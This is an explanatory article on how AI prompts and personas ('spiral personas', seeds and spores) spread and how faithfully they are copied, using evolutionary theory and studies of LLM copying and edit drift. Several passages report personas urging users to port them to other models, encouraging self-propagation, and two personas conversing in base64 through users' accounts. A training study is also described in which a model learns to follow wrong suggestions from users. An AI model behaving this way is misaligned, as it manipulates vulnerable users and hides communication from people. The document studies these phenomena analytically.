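# Heritability and Copying Fidelity of AI Prompts and Personas

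## What is copied when a prompt or persona spreads

A persona is a character that a large language model can keep up in conversation, with a recognisable style, claims and aims. A suitable opening prompt will often bring it out. People post the prompt, save it, paste it into another chatbot or ask a model to write a new version, and some versions spread more widely than others. Biology has a well-developed theory of what happens when things that reproduce differ in how many offspring they leave. Whether that theory applies to prompts depends largely on whether the feature that made one version spread is preserved in later versions.

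In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on chatbot personas whose users then worked to create more of them. She named them "spiral personas" after a symbol they used often. They talked at length about spirals, recursion and their self-awareness, and they often ended messages with strings of emoji and alchemical signs. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few in the months that followed and a sudden rise at the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT.

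### Seeds, spores and the persona life cycle

Typically, a user reports having "awakened" an AI, sometimes after pasting in a prompt found online. Some weeks later, the user introduces the persona on Reddit, with a short preamble by the user and a long manifesto by the persona. The two now call themselves a "dyad". They then start a subreddit or website, write a treatise on consciousness, campaign for AI rights, or share prompts for other people to try. By June and July, some accounts were posting almost only model-written text, and pairs of personas held long exchanges through their users' accounts. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. Lopez warned that the timing varied widely between cases and that she had ordered the phases partly for the sake of the story.

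Most of the texts that spread are seeds or spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to call up a certain kind of persona in a new conversation. A spore is a stored description of one particular persona that lets the user call it up again later or on another model. Lopez reports that the user-AI dyads designed seeds to spread and tested them before sharing them, and that the few she tried herself worked about half the time. Users made spores with the help of circulating guides, mainly for their own use, though some posted theirs widely. It was fairly common for users to move a persona to another company's model, often at the AI's suggestion.

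Lopez collected her cases by hand, reading through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and a few other sites. She did not draw them from a defined population, so her essay cannot give the share of users affected or the share of seeds that failed. She would also have missed any persona that never led a user to post in public, a gap that matters when studying how well personas spread. She found only a few transcripts of the conversations in which personas first appeared. The essay is good evidence that people share these texts and of the routes they use, but it offers much less evidence of how faithfully anything is copied.

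### One generation, step by step

A generation of a prompt or persona is one transfer from one conversation, agent or user to the next. It begins when a text enters a model's context, which is the text the model processes before it replies. The user pastes a seed or uploads a saved spore, or the chat service inserts notes kept from earlier conversations. Software pastes and loads text without error, but people are less reliable. When Lopez asked several models to interpret a message made of symbols, she left out the opening character and the numbering of a list, and had to rerun some of the tests.

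The model then replies in character. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from weighted possibilities, so the same seed leads to different conversations. The user's replies also change the conversation's course. After an hour, the context may hold a paragraph of seed and many pages of exchange that no other copy of the seed has produced.

Next, the user may take text out of the conversation. Forwarding the original seed unchanged or saving the whole transcript produces an exact copy. The user may instead ask the persona for a new seed or a description of itself. In this case, called regeneration, the model composes a new text, so wording, order and emphasis can all change. Any of these texts may then be put into another context, which begins the next generation. Lopez suspected that the elaborate call-signs and sign-offs in conversations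 between personas existed partly to show users which portion to copy.

Regeneration can introduce errors even when the aim is an exact rendering. In one exchange that Lopez decoded, two personas had switched to base64, a scheme that turns ordinary text into letters, digits and a few symbols. A program does this without errors, but the encoded messages were corrupt in places and the spelling had become much worse, so Lopez concluded that the models were producing the code themselves, token by token.

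Actual lineages, in which each prompt or persona derives from the one before, mix the two kinds of copying. A commenter on Lopez's essay described feeding transcripts from one model to another. Because whole transcripts took up too much room, the commenter then told the AI to condense itself into a short "personality sigil" and opened later chats with that text. The transcripts were copied exactly, the model rewrote them once, and every later use was an exact copy of the condensed version. The number of generations alone is therefore a poor guide to how much error has built up, since a lineage can be rewritten once in dozens of generations or in every one. The commenter reported that the same persona came back on models from several companies, but this is one person's impression, and by their own account they were in an altered mental state for months around that time.

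### The text and the behaviour

Biologists distinguish the genotype, the genes an organism carries, from the phenotype, the body and behaviour those genes help produce. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins (1986) illustrated the distinction with a program that drew branching figures from nine numbers. Each "child" inherited its parent's numbers with one raised or lowered by 1, and the program drew the child's figure from those numbers without copying any of the parent's drawing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a related distinction between replicators, which make copies of themselves, and interactors, which meet the environment as wholes and whose success or failure causes some replicators to be copied more than others.

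A seed's text resembles a genotype, and the persona's behaviour in conversation resembles a phenotype, though which of the two is the replicator is disputed. The distinction is useful because two seeds with hardly a phrase in common might produce much the same persona, and one seed might produce noticeably different personas on different occasions. "Copying fidelity", the closeness of a copy to its source, therefore means little unless we specify whether we are comparing words, meaning or behaviour.

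The comparison with biology is loose, mainly because the model supplies most of the behaviour. A seed is short, and the fluent prose, mystical imagery and readiness to go along with the user come from the model's training. One commenter on Lopez's essay compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold on contact. A prion passes on very little information because the other proteins were already capable of misfolding, and a seed might likewise trigger a state that the model could enter without it. Genes also need a cell to do anything, but an organism gets its first cell from its parents, whereas a persona runs on a model that a company owns and can replace overnight.

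When a persona writes its own spore, it bases the description on the conversation so far, including any accidents, so traits acquired in one conversation can pass to the next. Biologists associate this kind of inheritance with Lamarck, and ordinary genes mostly rule it out. Dawkins's program did not allow it either, since the program would have had to measure a finished drawing and work out a new set of numbers from it. Whatever the description leaves out is lost unless the model happens to supply it again. A user who pastes the old seed instead avoids both effects.

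### From sorting to cumulative selection

None of this excludes natural selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and wrote that a population would evolve just as well if the correlation came from culture. A seed reproduces by leaving further working copies, and the number of those copies is its fitness. The third condition then requires that versions derived from a widely copied seed also tend to leave more working copies than average.

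Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed that a single step of change does not require heritable fitness. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, average height rises in the next generation, even if height has no effect on reproduction from then on. In this case height is heritable but fitness is not, and Lewontin's later formulation requires only heritable traits. A long run of improvement does require heritable fitness, because the inherited trait has to keep affecting reproduction.

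Godfrey-Smith also insisted that the likeness between parent and offspring is comparative, with no fixed standard of accuracy. Given the other conditions, parent and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. The fact that spiral personas all talk about spirals therefore does not show that they inherit anything. If they all do, each resembles every possible parent equally, and selection cannot act on the resemblance. Lopez thought that the main themes had mostly arisen independently, since users were upset to find what they took for their private insights turning up elsewhere. Better evidence of inheritance would be a quirk that recurs among the descendants of one seed and is rare among the descendants of others.

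Even when all the conditions are met, a population may not change. Godfrey-Smith took an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which richer individuals leave more offspring and wealth runs in families, yet the population stays the same because offspring tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. This bias in inheritance cancels the effect of selection. A model that shifts every prompt it rewrites toward its own tendencies could cancel selection among prompts in the same way.

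Sorting a set of things is also different from improving on them. Suppose the members of a forum try fifty seeds and drop all but the best. Repeating the test on the same fifty would never produce a better seed. Dawkins called this single-step selection, and contrasted it with cumulative selection, in which each round starts from the product of the last, so that small improvements build on one another. Clouds cannot undergo cumulative selection, because although a cloud may break up into daughter clouds, the daughters resemble it no more than they resemble other clouds.

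Dawkins's demonstration used a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, typed on a 27-key keyboard. The chance of producing it in one random attempt is about 1 in 10^40. His program started from a random string, copied it repeatedly with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line, and then copied that one. Three runs reached the line after 43, 64 and 41 generations. Dawkins pointed out that the program has a distant target, which evolution lacks, but the advantage of keeping partial successes does not depend on having one.

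*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) generalizes that arithmetic. Random guessing takes b^L attempts on average to find a sequence of L characters from an alphabet of b letters. If correct characters are kept and a wrong one has probability p of being corrected in a given step, the search takes L/p − (L − 1) steps even in the worst case, where the characters must be corrected in one fixed order. At one guess per second, a 23-letter version of the line takes about ten minutes to find this way and about 10^25 years by random guessing. Adding searchers helps random guessing only a little. A single searcher with a billion guesses can expect to find a sequence of about 6 letters, and a billion such searchers can expect to find one of about 12.

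Arthur calls a search cumulative when the time it needs grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of small changes that make up the result. He gives three conditions: features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and the rate of variation stays below an error threshold. Lewontin's recipe is a special case. Above the threshold, the process loses earlier gains too quickly to build on them, and the search amounts to guessing. For example, if each of 23 correct letters has a 90 percent chance of surviving a copy, all 23 survive only about 9 percent of the time.

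Under cumulative selection, a seed might acquire a phrase that makes users more likely to post it. One of its descendants might keep the phrase and gain a line that makes it work on a second model, and a later one might keep both and gain something else. Whether this can happen depends partly on fidelity, which is how much of a seed's wording, meaning and effect survives when a user pastes it or a model rewrites it. It also depends on whether rewrites vary widely enough to produce an occasional improvement or all tend toward phrasing the model would have produced anyway. Finally, the descendants of a seed that spread well would have to spread better than the descendants of one that did not, which nobody can check without a record of which text came from which.

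## How to measure inheritance and the response to selection

Suppose that someone has kept such a record for a set of prompts and has scored each prompt for a trait, say persuasiveness. The usual measure of inheritance is the slope of a line. Plot the average score of each parent's copies against the parent's own score, and draw the straight line that fits the points best. Its slope, b, is the difference we should expect between the copies of two parents whose scores are one point apart. In symbols,

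b = Cov(z, z′) / Var(z)

Here z is a parent's score and z′ is the average score of its copies. Var(z) is the variance of the parents' scores, the average squared distance from their mean. Cov(z, z′) is the covariance of the two scores and is positive when high-scoring parents tend to have high-scoring copies. On average, copies keep all of the difference between their parents' scores if b is 1, and none of it if b is 0.

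### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use heritability to predict how far one round of selection will move a population. Their formula, as Frank explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), is

R = h²S

The response, R, is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The selection differential, S, is the average score of the parents, counting each parent once for every copy it leaves, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of S that reaches the offspring, and for prompts with a single parent we can use b in place of h². If the prompts that people copy score 2 points above average and b is 0.5, the next generation should score 1 point higher on average.

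The prediction holds only under demanding assumptions. According to *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a study of body mass in wild birds, the trait must itself affect fitness, and the analysis must include any genetically correlated traits that also affect fitness. Breeders can meet that condition by choosing parents for the trait, but it is much harder to meet in nature. Prompts could easily violate it. A prompt posted by a popular account might be rated more persuasive and copied more often because of the account, and copies posted by other people would inherit neither advantage. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* adds that the formula assumes a straight-line relation between parent and offspring and strictly predicts only the first generation, because selection changes the variation that later rounds depend on.

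The formula also omits changes not caused by selection. Field biologists sometimes add a term for them, as *Different mechanisms underpin the decline in growth of anchovies and sardines* did for differences between the environments of parents and offspring. For prompts, the missing term is the change in the average caused by copying itself.

### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 accounts for both kinds of change exactly:

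w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

A prompt's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over all the parents. The average of the score z is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to copies. For a single prompt, Δz is the average score of its copies minus its own score. The covariance of w and z measures selection, and it equals the selection differential S when w̄ is 1. The other term, E(wΔz), is the transmission bias, the average change that copying causes. E means the average over all parents, so multiplying Δz by w gives more weight to prompts with many copies and none to prompts without any.

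In a hypothetical example, four prompts score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on persuasiveness and are copied 0, 1, 1 and 2 times. A model rewrites a prompt each time someone passes it on, and each copy scores halfway between its parent's score and 3.

| Parent's score (z) | Copies left (w) | Score of each copy | Change in copying (Δz) | w × Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no copies | does not count | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
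| 6 | 1 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.5 | −2.5 | −5 |

The prompts leave one copy each on average, so w̄ is 1 and can be ignored. The four parents average 5, or 6.5 when each is counted once per copy, so selection adds 1.5. The last column sums to −7, or −1.75 per parent, so copying lowers the mean by 1.75. The mean therefore falls from 5 to 4.75, even though the better prompts leave more copies and b is 0.5.

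The breeder's equation alone would have predicted a rise of 0.75. Frank's rearrangement of the Price equation explains the difference. When w̄ is 1 and the parent-offspring relation is a straight line, it reads Δz̄ = bS + E(Δz), where E(Δz) is the average change during copying, with every parent counted equally. If each of the four prompts had left one copy, the mean would have dropped by one point, to 4. Selection offset 0.75 of that drop, but an observer who saw only the falling average would have missed its effect. If the model instead raised prompts' values during copying, an observer could mistake the resulting rise for selection.

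Critics have called the equation a tautology, true of any two populations and therefore uninformative. Frank accepts that it is a mathematical identity but argues that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. The equation cannot forecast many generations by itself, because it requires new figures for fitness and copying in each generation.

The equation also applies outside biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring responses more probable. The "fitness" of a response is the factor by which training changes its probability. They rewarded a small model for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every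 wrong suggestion in the tests, even though they had not rewarded agreement. The covariance tracked the change closely. Persuasiveness could spread among prompts in the same indirect way if persuasive prompts happened to be short and people preferred short ones. Soubki and colleagues could set the copying term to zero because a response that flatters the user still does so after training, but a prompt may lose the trait when a model rewrites it.

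Some prompts have no parent, because people write new ones and a model may produce a similar persona unprompted. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a separate term for parentless individuals. If a fifth of the next generation in the example were new prompts averaging 7, the overall mean would rise to 5.2, while the descendants of the old prompts would still average 4.75. A forum's prompts could therefore improve for years even if inheritance contributed nothing to the improvement.

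### How far selection can raise the average

The example can be continued for many generations, given some further assumptions. What follows is a derivation from a simple linear model, and nobody has established that real prompts obey it. Suppose copying pulls every score toward an attractor A, as repeated rewriting by a model appears to do for some features of text. A copy keeps a fraction b of its parent's distance from A, and selection adds the same S in every generation. If the current mean is m, the parents average m + S once we count them by their copies, and so

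next mean = A + b(m + S − A)

The mean stops changing when the next mean equals m. Solving for m gives

m = A + bS/(1 − b)

In the example, A is 3, S is 1.5 and b is 0.5, so the mean settles 1.5 above the attractor, at 4.5. The prompts people copy then average 6, and rewriting brings the average of their copies halfway back to 3, to 4.5. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes the general case, an equilibrium where the gain from selection equals the loss in transmission.

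The limit is very sensitive to b. With b at 0.9 and the same selection, the mean would settle 13.5 above the attractor, nine times as far. On a ten-point scale it would reach the top first, so the attractor would no longer be the main obstacle. With b at 1 there is no limit, and the mean rises by S every generation. Progress toward the limit is also slower when b is high, because the remaining distance is multiplied by b each generation. At 0.9, that distance takes about seven generations to halve.

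Holding S constant is the least realistic assumption. The four parents in the example have a variance of 5, but their copies have a variance of only about 0.7, because selection and the pull toward 3 both bring the scores closer together. If people's preference for persuasive prompts stayed just as strong, S would drop from 1.5 to about 0.2 in the next round. Something has to replace the lost variation, and random copying error can do it, so some error is useful to selection. Frank makes the same point about mutation, which can increase variation without pushing the average in any direction. A consistent pull toward A works against selection whenever the favoured prompts lie away from A.

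### Copying fidelity is different from heritability

Because b concerns the differences between sources, it does not measure fidelity, which is how closely a copy matches its source. If everyone pastes the same text, every copy is perfect, but selection has no variation to act on. In that case b is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero.

In an experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), copying fidelity was high, but there was no surviving variation with which to test inheritance. The models write the code from which their own offspring develop. The researchers followed one lineage for three generations, sampling 20 offspring each time, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. All the others carried a fatal error, since almost any change breaks a program. The researchers then added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that the models copy and the computer never runs.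 In one viable offspring, "ever" had turned into "evs." in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those 20. The lineage could therefore pass on a neutral change, one with no effect on how well the code spreads.

Conversely, a paraphrase with low fidelity in wording can still pass on the difference that affects sharing. Suppose one of two seeds invites the user to name the persona, and that invitation is what makes people share the result. A rewrite that keeps the invitation passes on this difference even if it changes every other phrase. Heritability can also be perfect when no copy matches its parent's score. If rewriting lowers every prompt's score by two points, the regression slope b is still 1.

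High fidelity can also hide a total loss of heritability. Suppose a hundred prompts share 95 percent of their wording and differ in success only because of the remaining 5 percent. If a model rewrote them all into one standard version, it would preserve 95 percent of each text and the average similarity score would be high, but b would fall to zero.

### The grain problem

Measured fidelity also depends on how finely we describe the thing copied. Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, illustrate this with an imaginary trait that learners copy with some scatter. If we divide the possible values into five classes, 33 percent of learners fall into the same class as the person they learned from. For the same behaviour, the figure is 68 percent with three classes, and 95 percent if we ask only whether the learner has the trait at all.

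Copying can look more faithful, but never less, when the same trait is described more coarsely. Potters who faithfully copy a particular shade of red have also copied red, but potters who copy red may not match the shade. Anyone who finds poor copying can therefore switch to coarser descriptions until the copying looks good. Charbonneau and Bourrat accuse defenders of memes, units of culture that supposedly replicate like genes, of doing this. Lasagne and ravioli count as faithful copies if the unit is "pasta". A statement about fidelity is complete only when it names the trait and the level of detail, and whether it is true is then a matter of fact.

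They also warn that changing the description can make natural selection itself appear or disappear, because standard definitions of selection require inheritance. Bourrat and Charbonneau (2022) later argue that genetics largely avoids this problem because genes pass from genotype to genotype and map onto phenotypes, which gives biologists a natural level at which to measure, while culture has no equivalent. Prompts fall between the two. Characters are a natural unit for text that users paste, much as bases are for DNA. But there is no reason to expect a model to preserve characters when it rewrites the text, so the researcher has to choose whether to measure wording, meaning or behaviour.

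The slope b also depends on that choice, but the research question narrows the options. A study of selection should measure the feature that made some parents spread more than others, finely enough to tell those parents apart.

### Fidelity and cumulative culture

Many researchers think accurate copying explains why human culture accumulates improvements while other animals' cultures mostly do not. Lewis and Laland (2012) tested this idea with a simulation in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. The simulated group starts with two simple traits and goes through 5,000 events. At each event, the group invents a simple trait from a fixed stock, combines two traits it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Each trait has a usefulness score, and less useful traits are more likely to be lost.

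Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of the four events and combined the number, complexity and usefulness of the resulting traits into one measure of cumulative culture. The loss rate mattered most, explaining 75 percent of the variance in that measure when they considered it alone. Combination explained 30 percent, and the rate of new invention made no significant difference. Culture accumulated only when the loss rate was 0.5 or less, and much more at 0.4 than at 0.5.

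Lewis and Laland's simulation used the loss rate as a stand-in for copying fidelity, on the grounds that accurately copied traits last longer in a population. It did not simulate copying itself. The threshold of 0.5 comes partly from arithmetic. In the main simulations the four probabilities add up to 1, so a loss rate above 0.5 means that traits vanish faster than they appear. The threshold does not mean that prompts need to be copied with 50 percent accuracy. Loss remained the most important factor when Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently, which is better evidence for their general claim.

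Other models give different thresholds. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 0.85, but only if social learning was already widespread. If most individuals began by learning alone, fidelity had to be nearly 100 percent. *Not by transmission alone* points out that Lewis and Laland's model also leaves out individuals, pairs and networks, all of which spread prompts.

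Experiments with people give the idea moderate support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which chains of participants made things like paper aeroplanes and baskets. It reports that improvements were more likely to accumulate when participants could use teaching or language, but it also cites experiments in which selectively copying successful solutions was enough, even though participants did not understand why the solutions worked. Prompt users seem able to do the same, since they can keep a prompt that works without knowing why. They can also ask a model to merge two prompts, which resembles the combination that had a large effect in Lewis and Laland's simulation.

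### Inheritance or a shared model

Estimating b for real prompts is harder than the formula suggests, because two prompts may resemble each other only because the same model wrote or answered both. Suppose model X produces personas that score about 8 whatever the prompt, model Y produces personas that score about 4, and users stay with the model they started on. Across all the parents and offspring, the slope is about 1, because offspring score about the same as their parents. Within either model the slope is zero, so nothing was inherited through the prompts. Biologists have a similar problem when they study families, because parents and children often share a home as well as genes.

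The first safeguard is to record each copy's parent when the copy is made. A researcher who instead assumes that the most similar earlier text was the parent will find a strong resemblance between parents and offspring because they were matched by resemblance.

The researcher then needs unrelated controls, so they pair each copy with another prompt from the parents' generation that came from the same model and deals with the same subject, and calculate the slope for these false pairs too. With models X and Y, the false pairs would also give a slope of 1, showing that parentage had contributed nothing. Inheritance should make the slope steeper for true pairs than for false ones. This comparison applies Godfrey-Smith's comparative test.

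Testing the offspring on several models helps show whether they resemble their parents only because they share a model. Biologists sometimes move eggs between nests so that young birds grow up away from their parents. Similarly, researchers can score a parent on one model and its copies on others, then calculate the slope separately for each pair of models. If the copies of the more persuasive parent still do better on models that wrote neither text, the shared model cannot be the reason. A slope that appears on only one model may still reflect real inheritance, but it is of little use to a lineage whose users switch to other models.

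Every parent prompt, including unpopular ones, should have the same number of copies, so that selection does not affect the estimate of b. Each score should average many conversations, because chance variation in the parents' scores flattens the line. If half the variance among parents is noise, the measured slope will be about half the true one. The experiment also needs many different parents, since a hundred copies of five parents still provide only five parents to compare. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) took several of these precautions with evolving prompts. They recorded every prompt's parent, added a condition in which survival was random and treated each whole run as one observation, but they used only one model.

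The same design can test whether fitness is heritable, which it must be for improvement to continue over many generations. The trait is then the number of copies each prompt leaves in a simulated population. The study has to run for at least one more generation to count how many copies those copies leave.

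## Sampling and paraphrase: how much changes in each copy

A model that repeats or rewrites a prompt produces the new text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which controls how much of the probability goes to the highest-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the candidates for the next position.

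Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of being chosen, with logits of 5 and 3. At a temperature of 1, the first has an 88 percent chance. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 98 percent, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 73 percent. At "temperature zero", the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

When a model paraphrases, many tokens would work equally well at most positions, so chance determines much of the wording. In a word-for-word copy, only one token is correct at each position, and the model usually gives it nearly all the probability. The small remaining chance of error can still add up over a long text. If the correct token has a 99.9 percent chance at every position, the chance of an exact copy is about 90 percent for 100 tokens, 61 percent for 500, and 14 percent for 2,000. *Verbatim Data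 Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this compounding to explain why models that reliably transcribe short data almost never transcribe long data perfectly. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every position, which isn't true of real copying errors.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but in practice it often does not because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

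Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the hardware splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a logit. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argue that this is the usual source of the variation, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). The calculation is often repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their requests join.

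Most of these differences have no effect, because the highest-scoring token stays the same. But when two tokens nearly tie, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that all the text from that point on may then diverge. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 completions with one of Alibaba's Qwen models at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for LMSYS's version of this software and 61.5 percent for the original.

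Like batch size, the type and number of processors and the number format change greedy output, according to evidence cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Still, the flips seem to be rare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) compared thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with the random seed fixed and found that they diverged at only a small number of token positions. Rounding should matter more for paraphrase than for exact repetition, since a paraphrase has many more near-ties.

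### Six ways of passing a text on

The table ranks six methods by how much content we expect each to lose in one pass, from least to most. No study cited here tested all six on the same prompts, so the order is a judgement based on the experiments below and on what each task requires.

| Method | Wording | Content |
|---|---|---|
| File copy or paste | Unchanged, unless a person selects the wrong portion | Unchanged |
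| Instructed verbatim repetition | Usually close, with occasional slips, early stops or overruns | Usually intact |
| Editing | Requested changes, plus some that nobody requested | Mostly intact, with occasional large losses |
| Free paraphrase | Mostly new | Gist survives, details shift |
| Translation | Entirely new | Depends heavily on the language and model |
| Summary | Mostly gone | Omitted material is lost |

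Translation is the hardest to rank. A competent model translating English into French may preserve more than a model paraphrasing freely, because a translator is supposed to keep every detail. Summary preserves the least because its purpose is to leave things out, but a lineage may need only one summary. The commenter on Lopez's essay who had an AI condense itself into a "personality sigil" did so once, then reused the text exactly.

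### How often models copy exactly

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a passage in a longer text and reproduce it character for character. Three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, succeeded 52 percent of the time on average. They did best on code, at 77 percent, followed by scientific articles at 62 percent and random strings at 55 percent. On legal contracts, they scored only 14 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 56 percent.

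These figures probably overstate the difficulty of repeating a seed. In the contract task, the model also had to find the right clauses and put them in a structured format. After extra training on the tasks, all three small models scored at least 90 percent on contracts, so they could reproduce the text. Some of the other failures were slight. One model changed a capital P to lower case in the middle of a random string, and another stopped after the first sentence of a passage. Rewording the instructions also changed scores. One rephrasing cut a model's score on scientific articles from 77 to 56 percent, though the equivalent rephrasing for code raised its score on that task.

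Random sampling caused few of these errors. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 barely changed the scores of the one model Zhang and colleagues tested this way, although their settings also excluded very unlikely tokens. Most of the failures must therefore have come from positions where the model gave the highest probability to a wrong token, or to stopping too early or too late. Such an error is likely to recur when the same model copies the same text again, so it would contribute more to transmission bias, the average change due to copying, than to random variation among copies.

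Newer and larger models still fail to copy some texts accurately. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy long strings made of two symbols and to convert lists of 200 to 500 numbers into a programming format. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below half, and also fell as the strings became more repetitive. Wen and colleagues suggest that models keep their place partly by finding the last few tokens they wrote in the source and copying what follows. If those tokens occur in many places, the model can continue from the wrong one.

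They chose these strings to be hard, and ordinary prose gives a model many more cues for keeping its place. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) found perfect copying of passages from recent scientific papers, but small errors in paragraphs of scrambled mock Latin. A short seed in plain English is more like the papers. The rows of emoji and symbols that spiral personas use may be more like the repetitive strings, and a model could easily drop or duplicate a few characters. None of these experiments used persona prompts, so an error rate for seeds would be a guess.

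### Relays of edits

Errors in a single copy matter more if they accumulate. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly. They paired every edit with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any remaining difference is damage.

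The researchers built 310 of these tests from real documents in 52 fields, including recipes, music notation, fiction and Python code. Most documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Each edit ran in a new session, so the model had the current files but none of the earlier work. A standard run had ten edits and ten reversals, or 20 interactions. A scoring program for each field then compared the result with the original on a scale where 100 means that nothing of substance had changed.

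| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 interactions was about half. Early scores did not predict later ones well. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20. In separate runs of 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7 and GPT 4.1 at 33.3. The loss slowed but continued in these runs. GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 interactions and 14 in the other 80.

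A few edit-and-undo pairs that each lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss, while many other pairs left the document almost untouched. Longer documents also degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000.

The standard runs also included distractors, related files that the model did not need for the task. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. When a persona rewrites its own seed late in a long conversation, the large amount of other text in its context might act as a distractor too.

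When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for running code and handling files, all four did slightly worse than without them. The models often wrote out whole files themselves instead of having a program move the text. An agent that can paste a prompt exactly may also retype it instead.

These relays show that models make unrequested changes when they regenerate a text, and that the changes build up, but they do not give an error rate for copying prompts. The edits were deliberately demanding, and most seeds are much shorter than the documents, so the scores probably exaggerate the damage that a request to repeat a seed would do. The test was lenient in other respects. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the edit, which made the edit easier to undo. The scoring also worked best for structured content and could easily miss a change of tone that would matter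 in a persona. Each relay continued from whatever the last step had produced, whereas people on a forum can drop a damaged seed and go back to an older one.

Newer models may also do better. OpenAI's GPT-4o is at the bottom of the table and its GPT 5.4 is near the top, though the versions tested are only 16 months apart.

### Chains of translations

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used texts of 100 to 200 words, closer to the size of a seed, with 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. A model translated each English text into another language and back, 100 times in a row. To track the loss of facts, the researchers split each new version into short claims and had another model check every claim against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, from 0 to 1.

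In one chain of translations through Thai, the original article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, the text said a bus had been fined. By the hundredth, it said a small car was receiving compensation after colliding with a rock, and it had added an explosion. Each version is a fluent news item, so a reader without the original would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

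The language made a large difference. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, translated news articles, the average loss per round was 0.004 through French and 0.018 through Thai. For Mistral 7B, another small model, the losses were 0.007 and 0.038. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of each language in the models' training data. Choosing one of the two models at random for each translation did not help in French. In Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, so the strength of the models mattered more than their number.

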